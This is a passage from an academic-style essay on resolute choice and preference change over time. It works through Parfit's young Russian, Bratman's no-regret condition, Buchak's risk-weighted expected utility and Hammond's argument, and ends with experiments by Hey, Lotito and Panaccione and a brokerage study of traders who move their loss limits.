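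Thinking of the older man as a different self helps the wife keep her promise, but it would not help her husband keep a resolution, because it is then unclear why the younger man's resolutions should bind the older one. Parfit sees some force in the objection that a person who promises on behalf of "all of my later selves" can commit only the present one.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this point against the example. If the change is deep enough to stop the husband from releasing his wife, it also stops the young man from disposing of the estate, because the land will belong to his later self, who would then be someone else. Beck adds that the husband has lost his socialism but keeps some of his memories, projects and traits of character, and so keeps some right to release her. The wife may also have changed as much as he has.

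### What regret can support

Michael Bratman's defence of resolve shows why it matters whether a temptation passes. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) imagines a diner who enjoys wine but also wants to work after dinner. As a general policy, she prefers one glass to two. Halfway through the meal, she would rather have a second glass, just this once.

Bratman thinks that departing from an earlier policy requires a justification. A present judgment that something else is better normally provides one, and he calls insisting on the policy anyway "policy worship." The second glass is an exception because the diner knows she will regret drinking it and be glad if she refuses. People who plan ahead normally identify with how they will see things later, so her present preference loses its usual authority and the policy stands.

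According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman's no-regret condition is that, other things being equal, a planner should not change a plan in ways she will regret at the plan's end or at appropriate stages along the way.

Suppose the young Russian had relied on a resolution, with no document and no promise from his wife. In middle age he can keep the land or give it away. He will not regret keeping it, because his old ideals are not coming back, but if he gives it away, he may regret that for the rest of his life. The no-regret condition therefore gives him no reason to keep his resolution, and under Bratman's normal rule he should act on his present preference.

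The directors are in the same position. If expansion leads to the large loss, they will wish they had held back. But the gamble was good by their own estimate, so they would regret their luck rather than their decision. Bratman accepts that regret is sometimes misguided, and he allows exceptions to the rule of avoiding it.

Bratman's other argument for willpower has the same limit. He thinks that attitudes which organise a person's life over time represent where that person stands better than attitudes confined to one occasion. This favours the diner's policy, which covers many evenings, over her wish for a second glass on one of them. But the older Russian's attachment to his estate shapes his plans for years ahead, as socialism once did, so by this standard it now represents where he stands.

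Some changes are harder to classify. A man might keep his estate at forty, feel content at fifty and return to socialism at seventy. Whether he will regret keeping the land depends on how far ahead he looks, and the condition does not settle which stages are appropriate.

*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) presents a counterexample to Bratman's condition and recasts it as a question of self-trust. It keeps the idea that the agent looks back, from a future standpoint, on how the self who intended and the self who acted were related. If self-trust is what matters, the young Russian needs grounds for distrusting his older self. Verbeek argues that the boy who expects to start liking girls has no such grounds, because he foresees a change in what is good for him, not a failure of judgment. The young Russian thinks his older self will be corrupt, but his only evidence is that the older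 man will reject his ideals, and the older man could just as well dismiss him as naive.

A plan may keep some force if the agent still believes in the value behind it. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight, while thinking throughout that the two values cannot be compared. Bratman thinks the young man governs himself at each moment, but less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision. The older Russian is different because he no longer accepts the ideal behind his plan.

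### Does Ulysses meet the conditions for resolve?

Steele and Stefánsson remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Ulysses does not meet the conditions for resolute choice, without stating those conditions. One way to work them out is to compare him with Rabinowicz's gambler, whose preferences violate independence. Defenders of resolve usually have this kind of agent in mind.

Once the gambler has won the draw, it would rather take the certain $1 million than gamble as planned. But if it were then asked to rank the two prospects it faced before the draw, it would rank them as it did then. Its attitudes have stayed the same, and only its position in the decision tree has changed. Ulysses's attitudes do change. If he were asked within earshot of the island to plan the voyage again from the beginning, he would plan to stay with the Sirens.

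On this reading, the remark describes a real difference. The gambler can defend its plan by a ranking it still holds, whereas Ulysses now rejects the ranking on which he based his. Like Ulysses, the later board rejects the ranking behind its plan. If it could choose again among the four original courses of action, it would launch and expand.

But a change in attitudes does not by itself rule out McClennen's argument, which requires only that the earlier and later selves both prefer the plan to what would have happened without it. Without resolve, Ulysses would have been tied to the mast. If he would still rather sail home with dignity than without it, even while he most wants to stay, then both selves prefer sailing home unrestrained to being tied to the mast. The Sirens' spell stops him from carrying out that plan, but the later directors are not under a spell.

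### What the later board owes to the plan

This mutual-benefit condition depends on how two selves rank the same outcomes, not on how long the change lasts, so it can hold after a lasting change and fail after a brief one.

The condition fails for the Russian because without the plan he would have inherited the land and kept it, and the plan gives his older self nothing he wants in return. Suppose instead that the estates belong to a socialist aunt, who will leave them to him only if she is convinced that he will give away the land and keep just the house. In middle age he would like to keep everything, but he would rather have the house than nothing, and without the plan he would have had nothing. The condition now holds, although his values have changed just as permanently.

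The staged launch resembles the story of the aunt only if today's board would have refused to launch without some protection. The plan to launch and never expand is worth 3 to both boards, but how much the later board gains from it depends on what today's board would otherwise have done.

| What today's board would have done without the plan | Value to today's board | Value to the later board | What the later board gains from the plan |
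|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to launch | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Launch with the lock | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Launch without the lock anyway | −5 | 7 | −4 |

If today's board would have launched unlocked anyway, it still gains 8 from restraint. But the later board would then have expanded and received 7. A plan that leaves the later board with 3 therefore makes it worse off, so the condition fails.

A board that was certain of the change would launch without the lock only if it trusted its successors not to expand, because −5 is its worst outcome. A board that put the chance of a change below one in eight would launch without the lock even if it expected changed directors to expand. If the change then came, those directors could truthfully reply that they would have had their 7 with or without the plan.

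The later self therefore has this reason to comply only if the earlier self would really have refused to go ahead. It has no such reason if the earlier self did not foresee the change, or was bluffing when it threatened to decline or buy the lock.

The later directors may not know what today's board would have done without the plan. Let r be the probability that it would have launched unlocked. If it would otherwise have bought the lock, the later board's expected payoff without the plan is 7r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 5r, which is less than the 3 it gets from the plan only if r is below one fifth. If no lock was available and today's board would otherwise have declined, the expected payoff is 7r, which is less than 3 only if r is below three sevenths. The later directors gain less from the plan when a lock was available, so they need to be surer that today's board would have bought it.

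Bratman doubts that selves at different times can bargain with each other, because the earlier self is gone when the later one acts and cannot respond if the later one breaks the agreement. An agent who gives in to a passing temptation at least returns to its earlier outlook and may resent having given in, but after a lasting change there is no later self with the earlier outlook to object.

Bratman prefers to compare a person's plans with the intentions of people who act together. The earlier self intends its intention to persist and lead to the later act, and the later self intends to carry out the earlier decision. A lasting change of values threatens this persistence. Bratman counts Ulysses at the mast as a success of self-management but not of self-governance, because the ropes stop him from governing himself when the Sirens call. The Russian's legal document manages his older self in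 a similar way.

### Whose preferences count?

If both selves can gain from a plan, we can recommend it without deciding whose preferences matter more. This is not possible in the Russian's case, because one of his selves must lose.

The simplest answer is that an agent whose preferences may change should still choose by its current beliefs and preferences, as the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2020. Hedden's view that rationality depends only on one's state of mind at the time supports this answer too. The young Russian should then sign the document, and the older one should try to get out of it. Likewise, today's board should buy the lock if it expects its successors to have different preferences, and if it hasn't bought the lock, those successors should expand.

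This answer protects later selves only as far as the present self happens to care about them. Parfit discusses a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that he may suffer for it in fifty years. Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about a future self with whom one has only weak psychological connections. But he compares future selves to future generations, who "have no vote", and argues that it is wrong to do to a future self what it would be wrong to do to other people.

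Letting the later self decide everything goes too far in the other direction, because someone who expected to become cruel would have to start helping their cruel later self now.

In 2006 Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people facing such choices should consult their preferences about their own preferences. The young Russian wants to remain a socialist all his life. But this preference can change too, and the older man may be glad he lost his ideals. The two selves then disagree about which preferences to have as well as about the land.

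Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group and has the present self choose by a weighted average of their values. In the staged launch, let w be the weight on today's board and 1 − w the weight on the later one. Expansion is then worth −5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 12w, and holding back is worth 3 whatever the weights, so holding back is better if w is above one third.

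Both boards can use this method and still disagree, because each may give itself more weight than the other.

| Weight each board gives itself | Value of expansion as today's board weighs it | Value of expansion as the later board weighs it | What the later board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 2.2 | Holds back |
| 70% | −1.4 | 3.4 | Expands |

If each board gives itself 60% of the weight, both value expansion at less than 3. Today's board can then launch without the lock and rely on its successors to hold back. At 70%, it needs the lock again. A later board that holds back for this reason is not resolute in McClennen's sense, because it is doing what it now thinks best after giving its predecessors their share of the weight. It can do this even though its own way of counting losses has changed permanently.

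That share may be small after a deep change. Pettigrew thinks a self deserves more weight the closer its values are to the agent's present values and the stronger its psychological connection to the present self. He also thinks people owe some weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit them now. The older Russian owes his younger self little for that reason, since he inherited the land rather than earning it.

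The method also needs a common scale. Isaacs objects that the utilities of standard decision theory do not allow comparisons between one set of preferences and another. The staged launch avoids this problem only because the example assumes that a unit of value means the same to both boards. Pettigrew also does not think that rationality fixes the weights. He allows a wide range of weights and relies partly on moral considerations to narrow it. One later board might therefore reasonably give its predecessors a weight of 30% and another 40%, and only the second would hold back.

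### Values that an agent cannot foresee

The Russian and the board both know what they will come to want, but L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about people who don't know this about themselves. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person's core preferences and also teaches them what something is like, which they could only have learned by going through it. One of Paul's main examples is having a first child.

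People must put a value on their own life as a parent to compare the expected value of having a child with that of remaining childless. Paul argues that they cannot, because the value depends on what that life will be like for them, and statistics about other parents are too coarse to tell them. Paul advises them to ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they will become.

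Pettigrew replies that people can treat an unknown value like any other uncertainty. They can use what parents report to estimate how likely they are to value parenthood highly, then average over the possibilities. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson object that people also care about things other than how their experiences will feel. The young Russian does not need to know what being a landlord is like to have a view about who should own the land.

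Transformative change makes the mutual-benefit condition harder to apply in advance, because today's board must know how its successors will rank the alternatives. Suppose the later directors would still like to expand but come to think that a limited launch is worse than no launch. A plan to launch and never expand would then leave them worse off than if their predecessors had not launched. Today's board can be more confident that the condition holds if the alternative is a limited launch with the lock. Whatever its successors think of a limited launch, they will probably prefer one without the lock, which costs the company an extra 1.

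## Can risk tolerance rise even when values stay the same?

The later directors in the staged launch accept more risk because they have come to count losses differently. But an agent can also take a gamble it planned to refuse when its values and attitude to risk stay the same. This can happen if some of the uncertainty resolves between the plan and the choice, and the agent's preferences violate independence. Rabinowicz's gambler had such preferences and became more cautious after its draw, but other agents with such preferences become bolder.

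### Independence and risk-weighted expected utility

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, states independence as a rule about mixing gambles. For any gambles A, B and C, and any probability p between 0 and 1, an agent should like A at least as much as B if and only if it likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C". In her example, someone would rather play for a 10% chance of winning a pitcher of beer than for a 20% chance of winning a pint. Independence requires them to keep this preference if they learn that they may not get to play.

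Each board in the staged launch adds up the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This satisfies independence, because what one outcome adds to the total never depends on the others. Expected utility theory evaluates gambles in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory. An agent may care about certainty or about how bad the worst case is, and these are features of a whole gamble.

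The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for such concerns. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) describes its agents as having a risk function r as well as probabilities and utilities. If the outcomes of a gamble run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, its value is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent counts on the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an even bet to win 200 or lose 100, for an agent with r(p) = p². The average gain is 50, but to this agent the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25.

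### An agent that becomes bolder

Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of getting to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and otherwise gets nothing. Its utility is linear in money. Before it learns whether it will get to choose, planning to take the certain 3,000 gives it a 25% chance of 3,000, and planning to gamble gives it a 20% chance of 4,000.

If the agent's risk function is r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, then r(0.25) is 0.15625 and r(0.2) is 0.104. The cautious plan is worth 468.75 and the bold one 416, so the agent plans to take the sure sum. But r(0.8) is 0.896, so the gamble is worth 3,584 once the agent reaches the choice, and the agent then prefers it. The risk function r(p) = (p + p²)/2 produces the opposite reversal.

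| | r(p) = 3p² − 2p³ | r(p) = (p + p²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw: plan to take the sure sum | 468.75 | 468.75 |
| Before the draw: plan to gamble | 416 | 480 |
| On arrival: take the sure sum | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| On arrival: gamble | 3,584 | 2,880 |
| Change | Becomes bolder | Becomes more cautious |

Gambling cuts the chance of a prize by a fifth both times, from 25% to 20% before the draw and from 100% to 80% on arrival. Since 3,000 is three quarters of 4,000, the agent prefers to gamble if the cut removes less than a quarter of the weight it gives to that chance. With the first risk function, the cut removes 33% of the weight before the draw and 10% on arrival, so the agent prefers to gamble only on arrival. With the second, it removes 23% and then 28%, so the agent prefers to gamble only before the draw. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the cut removes 20% both times,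 so the draw doesn't change its preference.

An agent can become bolder even if it is cautious at all odds, unlike one with the first risk function, which exaggerates good odds and shrinks poor ones. Suppose r(p) = p², the chance of winning 4,000 rises to 90%, and the agent receives 3,000 if it never reaches the choice. A plan to take the sure sum now guarantees 3,000. A plan to gamble brings a 2.5% chance of nothing and a 22.5% chance of an extra 1,000, so it is worth 0.975² × 3,000 + 0.225² × 1,000 = 2,902.5. The agent therefore plans to take the sure sum. When it reaches the choice, the gamble is worth 0.9² × 4,000 = 3,240, so it prefers to gamble. If it received nothing for missing the choice, it would plan to gamble from the start.

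### Hammond's argument for expected utility

Hammond, who devised the potential addict example, argued in 1988 that rational agents must avoid all such reversals, and that only expected utility maximisers can. His central principle, which he called consequentialism, was that only the consequences of acts should guide choice. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) restates the result for agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. If such an agent accepts separability and treats two successive draws as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall probabilities, it is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence.

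The core of the proof is that every violation of independence produces a decision tree in which the agent's plan and its choice conflict. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C". In the corresponding tree, it reaches a choice between A and B with probability p and otherwise gets C. By separability, it will choose A if it reaches that choice, as it would if the tree began there. Before the draw, however, it prefers the plan to choose B.

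These conflicts can be expensive. If the bolder agent is sophisticated, it foresees that it will gamble, and will pay up to 468.75 − 416 = 52.75 to fix its choice before the draw. If it pays 50, it ends up with either 2,950 or a loss of 50, which is 50 worse in each case than following the same plan without the fee. It has also paid to choose with less information, since the only new thing it would have known later was that it had won the draw.

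### Machina and McClennen reject separability

The result of Hammond's theorem depends on all of its conditions holding together. Etchart-Vincent points out that an agent can therefore keep its unorthodox preferences and remain consistent if it gives up another condition. It could refuse to treat two draws as equivalent to one, but this makes decision trees awkward to calculate. The economist Mark Machina and McClennen both give up separability instead.

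Machina (1989) illustrates his view with a mother who, like the one in Verbeek's example, has one gift for two children. She doesn't mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. This preference violates independence, which requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the gift to either child. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the gift. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, and do so again after the next toss. She refuses, telling him that he has had his chance.

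An agent that reasons like this mother still takes the 75% chance of getting nothing into account after escaping it. When it reaches the choice, it sees the sure sum as part of a prospect worth 468.75 and the gamble as part of one worth 416, so it prefers the sure sum and needs no willpower to choose it. McClennen's agent, by contrast, would prefer the gamble if it considered the choice afresh. Etchart-Vincent thinks that Machina's examples make resolve look easier than it usually is.

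Machina's reply also makes a choice depend on where the decision tree began. Two agents with the same risk function and the same options will choose differently if one reached those options through a chance draw and the other had them from the start. That seems right for the mother, because fairness depends on history, but it is harder to accept for money. An agent that counted every risk it had ever escaped might take the sure sum because of a lucky draw it could barely remember.

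Perhaps the history changes the outcome itself. In *Managed Expectations Theory*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (2025) propose that the likelihoods people assign in advance are reference points that affect how good an outcome later is to them. In that case, 3,000 after a lucky draw is a different outcome from 3,000 that was never in doubt, and the reversal need not violate independence. But Thoma argues that we can imagine someone who wants only money and still has preferences of this kind, and it isn't obvious that such a person is irrational.

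She thinks Hammond's argument fails because it relies on two standards at once, and each supports only one of his requirements. If we judge an agent by its preferences among the prospects still open to it, it should gamble on arrival, even if it once planned otherwise. If we instead judge it by its preferences among the prospects open at the start, it should take the sure sum, whatever it would choose afresh.

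The philosopher Brian Weatherson holds that if it is rational to decide in advance to do something on reaching a certain point, it must also be rational to do it on getting there. He argues that this principle forces Buchak's risk function to be r(p) = p. Machina would answer that the advance decision concerns a whole gamble and the later one only a fragment of it. Weatherson accepts that breaking his principle need not cause a sure loss, so the disagreement is over whether breaking it is irrational in itself.

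### Would the agent hire itself?

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, turn the mismatch into an objection that does not depend on choosing twice. They imagine an investor leaving instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which options the broker will face. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the broker must choose between the sure 3,000 and the gamble. The bolder agent will tell the broker to take the sure sum, although it would gamble if it faced that choice itself, so it wouldn't hire a broker who chose as it does.

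Pettigrew and colleagues call a decision theory self-undermining if it rules out its own way of choosing, and argue that no such theory can be correct. They show that any violation of independence produces such a case, though only for particular beliefs about which choices lie ahead. The problem also arises in some ordinary situations. In the Oxford lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) considers someone who will be offered a £10 bet on a tennis player at an unknown price, with every price equally likely. Anyone who uses Buchak's rule with any risk function except r(p) = p would rather delegate the decision to someone with different probabilities or a different risk function.

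The handout also illustrates the older worry about sure losses. One bookmaker sells a bet for £1 that pays £3 if the player wins, and another sells the same bet on her losing. An agent that thinks the match is even and has r(p) = p³ values each bet at −1 + 0.125 × 3 = −0.625. It refuses both, although taking both would have earned it £1 whoever won.

Resolute choice helps with both problems. An agent that knows both bets are coming can compare complete plans, see that taking both guarantees £1, and carry out that plan. More generally, an agent that compares every plan in the tree, never picks one that another beats in every event, and then keeps to its choice cannot bring a sure loss on itself. This protects it only against offers it foresees. Pettigrew lists resolute choice among the possible defences against sure-loss arguments. He says that three of the others fail against the charge of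 self-undermining, but does not say this of resolute choice. A resolute agent could use Buchak's rule once, to write its instructions, and then follow them as its broker would.

### Jaffray's procedure

Comparing complete plans takes a lot of work. A tree with 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million plans, and without separability the agent can't use backward induction to find the best one. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has objected that Buchak's agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that they are still rational.

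Jaffray (1999), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, tries to recover most of that tool. His example involves an agent that dislikes unknown odds and an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can toss a coin, then choose between red and black after heads, or between red and yellow after tails. Bets on black or yellow carry a small bonus, but the agent knows it will pick red each time, because only red has known odds. Or it can accept a ready-made bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, with half the bonus. The coin makes the overall chance of winning this bet one third, so a sophisticated agent takes it, even though it could have kept the whole bonus by choosing black after heads and yellow after tails itself.

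Jaffray's procedure has four steps:

1. Try several sets of probabilities for the possible events. For each set, use ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain. No other plan does better than one of these in every event.
2. Cut the tree down to the branches that these plans use.
3. At the last choices, let each self provisionally pick the continuation it likes best, by its own way of valuing gambles.
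4. Work back to the start, letting each earlier self choose among continuations that fit together as part of one of the original plans. Later selves switch where necessary.

The fourth step matters because even if each self follows some good plan, their choices can combine parts of different plans into a bad one. Jaffray shows that if each self is only required to make choices that belong to some good plan, the agent will never pay to return to where it started or to avoid information, but it may still end up with a plan that does worse than another in every event.

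The procedure examines only the plans generated in its first step, so it can miss the agent's preferred plan. It also assumes that later selves will switch whenever an earlier one needs them to, which Jaffray finds unrealistic. In a second version, each self accepts a continuation only if it falls short of the best one that self could secure by no more than a fixed amount. In the tree with the 25% draw, the self that reaches the later choice must give up 3,584 − 3,000 = 584 to keep to the cautious plan, so it gambles if its limit is 500. In larger trees, every plan on the list may be unacceptable to at least one self, in which case the procedure finds nothing. Jaffray's account of how willing selves can coordinate does not explain why they should be willing.

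### The gambler who plays on

The economist Nicholas Barberis applied the same kind of reversal to casinos in 2012. His gambler follows prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Such a person measures gains and losses from a reference point, gives extra weight to small chances, and takes risks to avoid a sure loss. Shefrin explains that these weights depend on an outcome's rank among all the possible outcomes, so they shift as some outcomes become impossible.

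Suppose a gambler can bet $10 on a fair coin up to five times, and plans to leave at the first loss. He can lose no more than $10, and has a 1 in 32 chance of winning $50. Although the bets are fair, the plan can attract him because he gives that small chance extra weight. If he loses the first toss, he can no longer win $50. Leaving now means accepting a sure loss of $10, while another toss gives him an even chance of getting his money back, so he plays on. If he keeps winning instead, winning $50 becomes likely enough that he no longer gives it extra weight, and he may want to leave early.

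The gambler's tastes are the same at the table as they were when he entered the casino. According to Barberis, his behavior depends on whether he foresees that he will want to abandon his plan and, if he does, whether he can commit himself in advance. A naive gambler goes in and chases his losses. A sophisticated one might leave his bank card at home, or stay away if he has no way to limit himself. Experiments have found a similar gap between the risks people plan to take and the risks they actually take.

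### Telling this reversal from a change of taste

If an agent plans to take the sure sum but then gambles, an observer cannot tell from this alone whether its taste for risk has changed. A few further questions can distinguish the two explanations.

| Question | Same values, some uncertainty resolved | Growing taste for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, would the agent have taken the gamble if offered it outright? | Yes | No |
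| After gambling, what would it plan for a new 25% draw with the same options? | To take the sure sum again | To gamble |
| Could it reverse if nothing uncertain happened between plan and choice? | No | Yes |

The second question is the most useful for an outsider, who can often watch an agent make its next plan but can rarely question it about the last one. An agent may both grow bolder in its tastes and react to a risk it has escaped.

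This reversal is hard to classify under the earlier distinction between a change of preference and a change of information. If the agent had known before the draw that it would win, it would have wanted to gamble, just as it does after winning. By that test, only its information has changed. A plan can usually allow for new information by including a clause that covers it. But this plan already had a clause for winning the draw, under which the agent would take the sure sum, and the agent now wants to break it.

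Resolve is easier to defend here than after a change of values. Like Rabinowicz's gambler, this agent still holds the ranking on which it based its plan, so the defence doesn't depend on whether its earlier or later values deserve more weight. If it would otherwise have paid 50 to bind itself, both its earlier and later selves can see that keeping to the plan without paying is better, since 3,000 is more than 2,950. If it could not have bound itself, its later self has less to gain from resolve, because without the plan it could have taken a gamble it values at 3,584.

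Thoma would not accept the agent's unchanged ranking of its original prospects as a sufficient defence of its choice. Someone who judges choices by the prospects still open will say that the original prospects are gone, so an old ranking of them is no more relevant than a tempted person's earlier resolution. The defence works only if the agent cares about the whole gamble it has faced, including the outcomes that did not occur.

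The later directors in the staged launch cannot use this defence, even if they care about such things, because each board maximises expected utility and no chance event comes between the launch and the decision to expand.

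## What do people do in experiments?

Economists who want to sort people into naive, sophisticated and resolute types have mostly studied reversals like that of Rabinowicz's gambler, which come from violating independence rather than from a change of values. This is because an experimenter can put a chance event between a plan and a choice, but can't easily change people's values in an afternoon.

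### Sorting people by their choices and bids

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 50 students at the University of York 12 decision trees, in three sets of four. The first set offered these choices:

| Tree | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | A 25% chance of £30, or a 20% chance of £50 |
| 2 | After winning a draw with a 25% chance: £30 for certain, or an 80% chance of £50 |
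| 3 | First, enter the draw in tree 2 or take a fixed bet that pays £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. Anyone who enters and wins then has the same choice as in tree 2 |
| 4 | A 25% chance of £30, a 20% chance of £50, or the fixed bet |

The third tree separates the types. Suppose a student's favourite plan is to enter the draw and gamble for the £50, but after winning the draw the student would prefer the certain £30. A naive student enters the draw intending to gamble, but takes the £30 after winning. The fixed bet would have paid £1 more than entering the draw and taking the £30, whether the draw was won or lost. A sophisticated student foresees the change of preference and takes the fixed bet. A resolute student enters the draw and, after winning, gambles as planned.

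Choices alone are unreliable evidence, because people who answer the same question twice give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore also measured how much the students valued each tree. They gave each student £20 and had groups of five bid for every tree. They then sold one tree, picked at random, to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid, so students did best by bidding what they thought a tree was worth.

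Naive and resolute students value a decision tree by its best plan, because both expect to carry it out. A sophisticated student values it by the plan they will actually follow, which may be worth less. The bids can therefore be used to identify the sophisticated students, and the choices after the draw can be used to separate the naive from the resolute. Hey and Lotito fixed the draws in the paid round so that students would reach those later choices, and they admit, "to our shame", that this was a deception.

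Hey and Lotito fitted a naive, a resolute and a sophisticated model to each student's bids and choices in all 12 trees, and classified the student by the model that fitted best. The models weight probabilities much as Buchak's risk function does, with expected utility as a special case. 25 students were naive, 20 were resolute and only 5 were sophisticated. Hey and Lotito had expected resolve to be difficult, but they suggest that students had time to settle on a strategy during the 15 minutes they spent practising and bidding on each set of trees.

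In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) gave 71 people in Rome, most of them students, a simpler task. Each person had €40 to divide between Left and Right. A draw with known odds picked one side, and the person lost whatever they had put on the other. They then divided the remaining money between Left and Right again, and a second draw decided how much of it they kept. Everyone faced 27 such problems with different odds and received their winnings from one.

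Hey and Panaccione also allowed for a myopic type, who makes the first division as if there were no second one. In one problem, Left has a 60% chance in the first draw and, if it comes up, an 80% chance in the second. They calculated what a moderately risk-averse person who violates independence would do:

| Type | Put on Left at first | Put on Left again if it comes up | Share of the remaining money |
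|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | 69% |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | 69% |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | 81% |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | 69% |

The naive and resolute types make the same first division, so only the second division can distinguish them. The sophisticated type puts less on Left in the first division than the other two do.

The two experiments gave quite different results. In the table below, "clear violators" are people whose fitted weights differed significantly from those of an expected utility maximiser. The York experiment used a stricter test for this than the Rome experiment.

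| Best-fitting type | York, all 50 | York, 28 clear violators | Rome, all 71 | Rome, 35 clear violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 | 39 | 24 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Myopic | – | – | 7 | 2 |

Many of these classifications are uncertain. For 35 of the 71 people in Rome, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Of the remaining 36, 61% were resolute.

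In an investment experiment where people did not know the exact odds, Georgalos (2016) found that most of those whose choices were sensitive to this ambiguity were sophisticated, and few were naive or resolute. A different type was most common in each of the three experiments, so none gives a reliable estimate of how people plan in general. The York and Rome results seem to be evidence against critics who say that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, though only if the people classed as resolute wanted to abandon their plans.

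### Restraint with nothing to resist

Suppose an outsider sees only that the company in the staged launch launched without a lock and never expanded. Its later directors may have wanted to expand but kept to the plan. Or they may not have wanted to expand, because they still gave losses triple weight. The outsider can't tell which, because the company acts the same way in both cases.

The York experiment has the same problem. A resolute student gambles for the £50 in both the second and third trees, because that was the better plan before the draw. An expected utility maximiser who likes the gamble does the same. None of the trees offered the certain £30 against the 80% chance of £50 without a draw beforehand, so Hey and Lotito never directly observed a resolute student preferring the £30. They inferred such preferences from how bids and choices varied with the odds, and the inference depends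 on whether they chose the right formula.

By Hey and Panaccione's test, 8 of the 20 resolute students and 15 of the 39 resolute people in Rome did not clearly violate expected utility theory, so some of them may never have been tempted to change their plans. Hey and Panaccione add that someone who divides money in proportion to the odds, without any plan, cannot be distinguished from one kind of expected utility maximiser. In a later experiment with unknown odds, *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues put expected utility maximisers in a separate category.

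Even when someone kept to a plan, their choices do not show whether they resisted a preference for the £30, like McClennen's agent, or had no such preference, like the mother in Machina's example. Hey and Lotito treat the two as equivalent.

Hey and Lotito point out that people who are asked for their plans have no incentive to answer honestly unless they must then do what they said, and that making them do it turns the plan into a precommitment. The question may also prompt people to plan when they otherwise would not have. Echenique and Tserenjigmid devised tests that don't require stated plans, but these need several observations of each person's choices, so they suit laboratories better than household surveys.

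### Planning to stop after losses

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage that makes them plan every trade by setting a loss limit and a gain limit. The trade closes automatically when the price reaches either limit, but until then the trader can move the limits or sell. Most trades were bets on currencies, and half lasted less than four hours.

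Of the traders, 46% usually set their loss limit closer than their gain limit, planning to get out after a small loss and hold on for a larger gain. Another 32% usually did the reverse, and 22% usually set the limits at equal distances, which was the default. But once a trade was losing money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and when a trade was making money, they most often sold before it reached the gain limit. After allowing for borrowed money, the median trade began with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit, but by the close the loss limit was 5.5 points wider.

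The traders knew they could move their limits, so they may not have meant them as firm plans. They may also have changed their minds about where prices were heading. To rule out these explanations, Heimer and colleagues ran an online experiment with 295 people and a fair coin. One group could bet 50 cents a round for up to 26 rounds, deciding each time whether to continue. A second group could play the same game but first had to set loss and gain limits that they could not change. A third could make only one bet.

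Of the people who set binding limits and chose to play, 84% set a lower limit for losses than for gains. The average limits were $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. By contrast, people who decided round by round were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. Barberis's model of the casino gambler predicts this pattern.

This comparison is between groups, so it does not show which individuals would have broken their plans. A further experiment came closer by having all 149 participants set limits before they learned whether the limits were binding. Of those who reached a limit they could override, 80.7% went on betting. The rest may have been resolute or may have been happy to stop.

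People seemed to value binding limits. They were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting with a binding limit than when deciding round by round, which suggests that some foresaw their own behaviour. But they were just as willing to start with a limit they could override as with a binding one, even though most who reached an overridable limit ignored it. A fully sophisticated gambler would not have relied on such a limit for protection. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". They warn that a European rule requiring investment firms to tell clients when a portfolio has fallen by 10% could likewise encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

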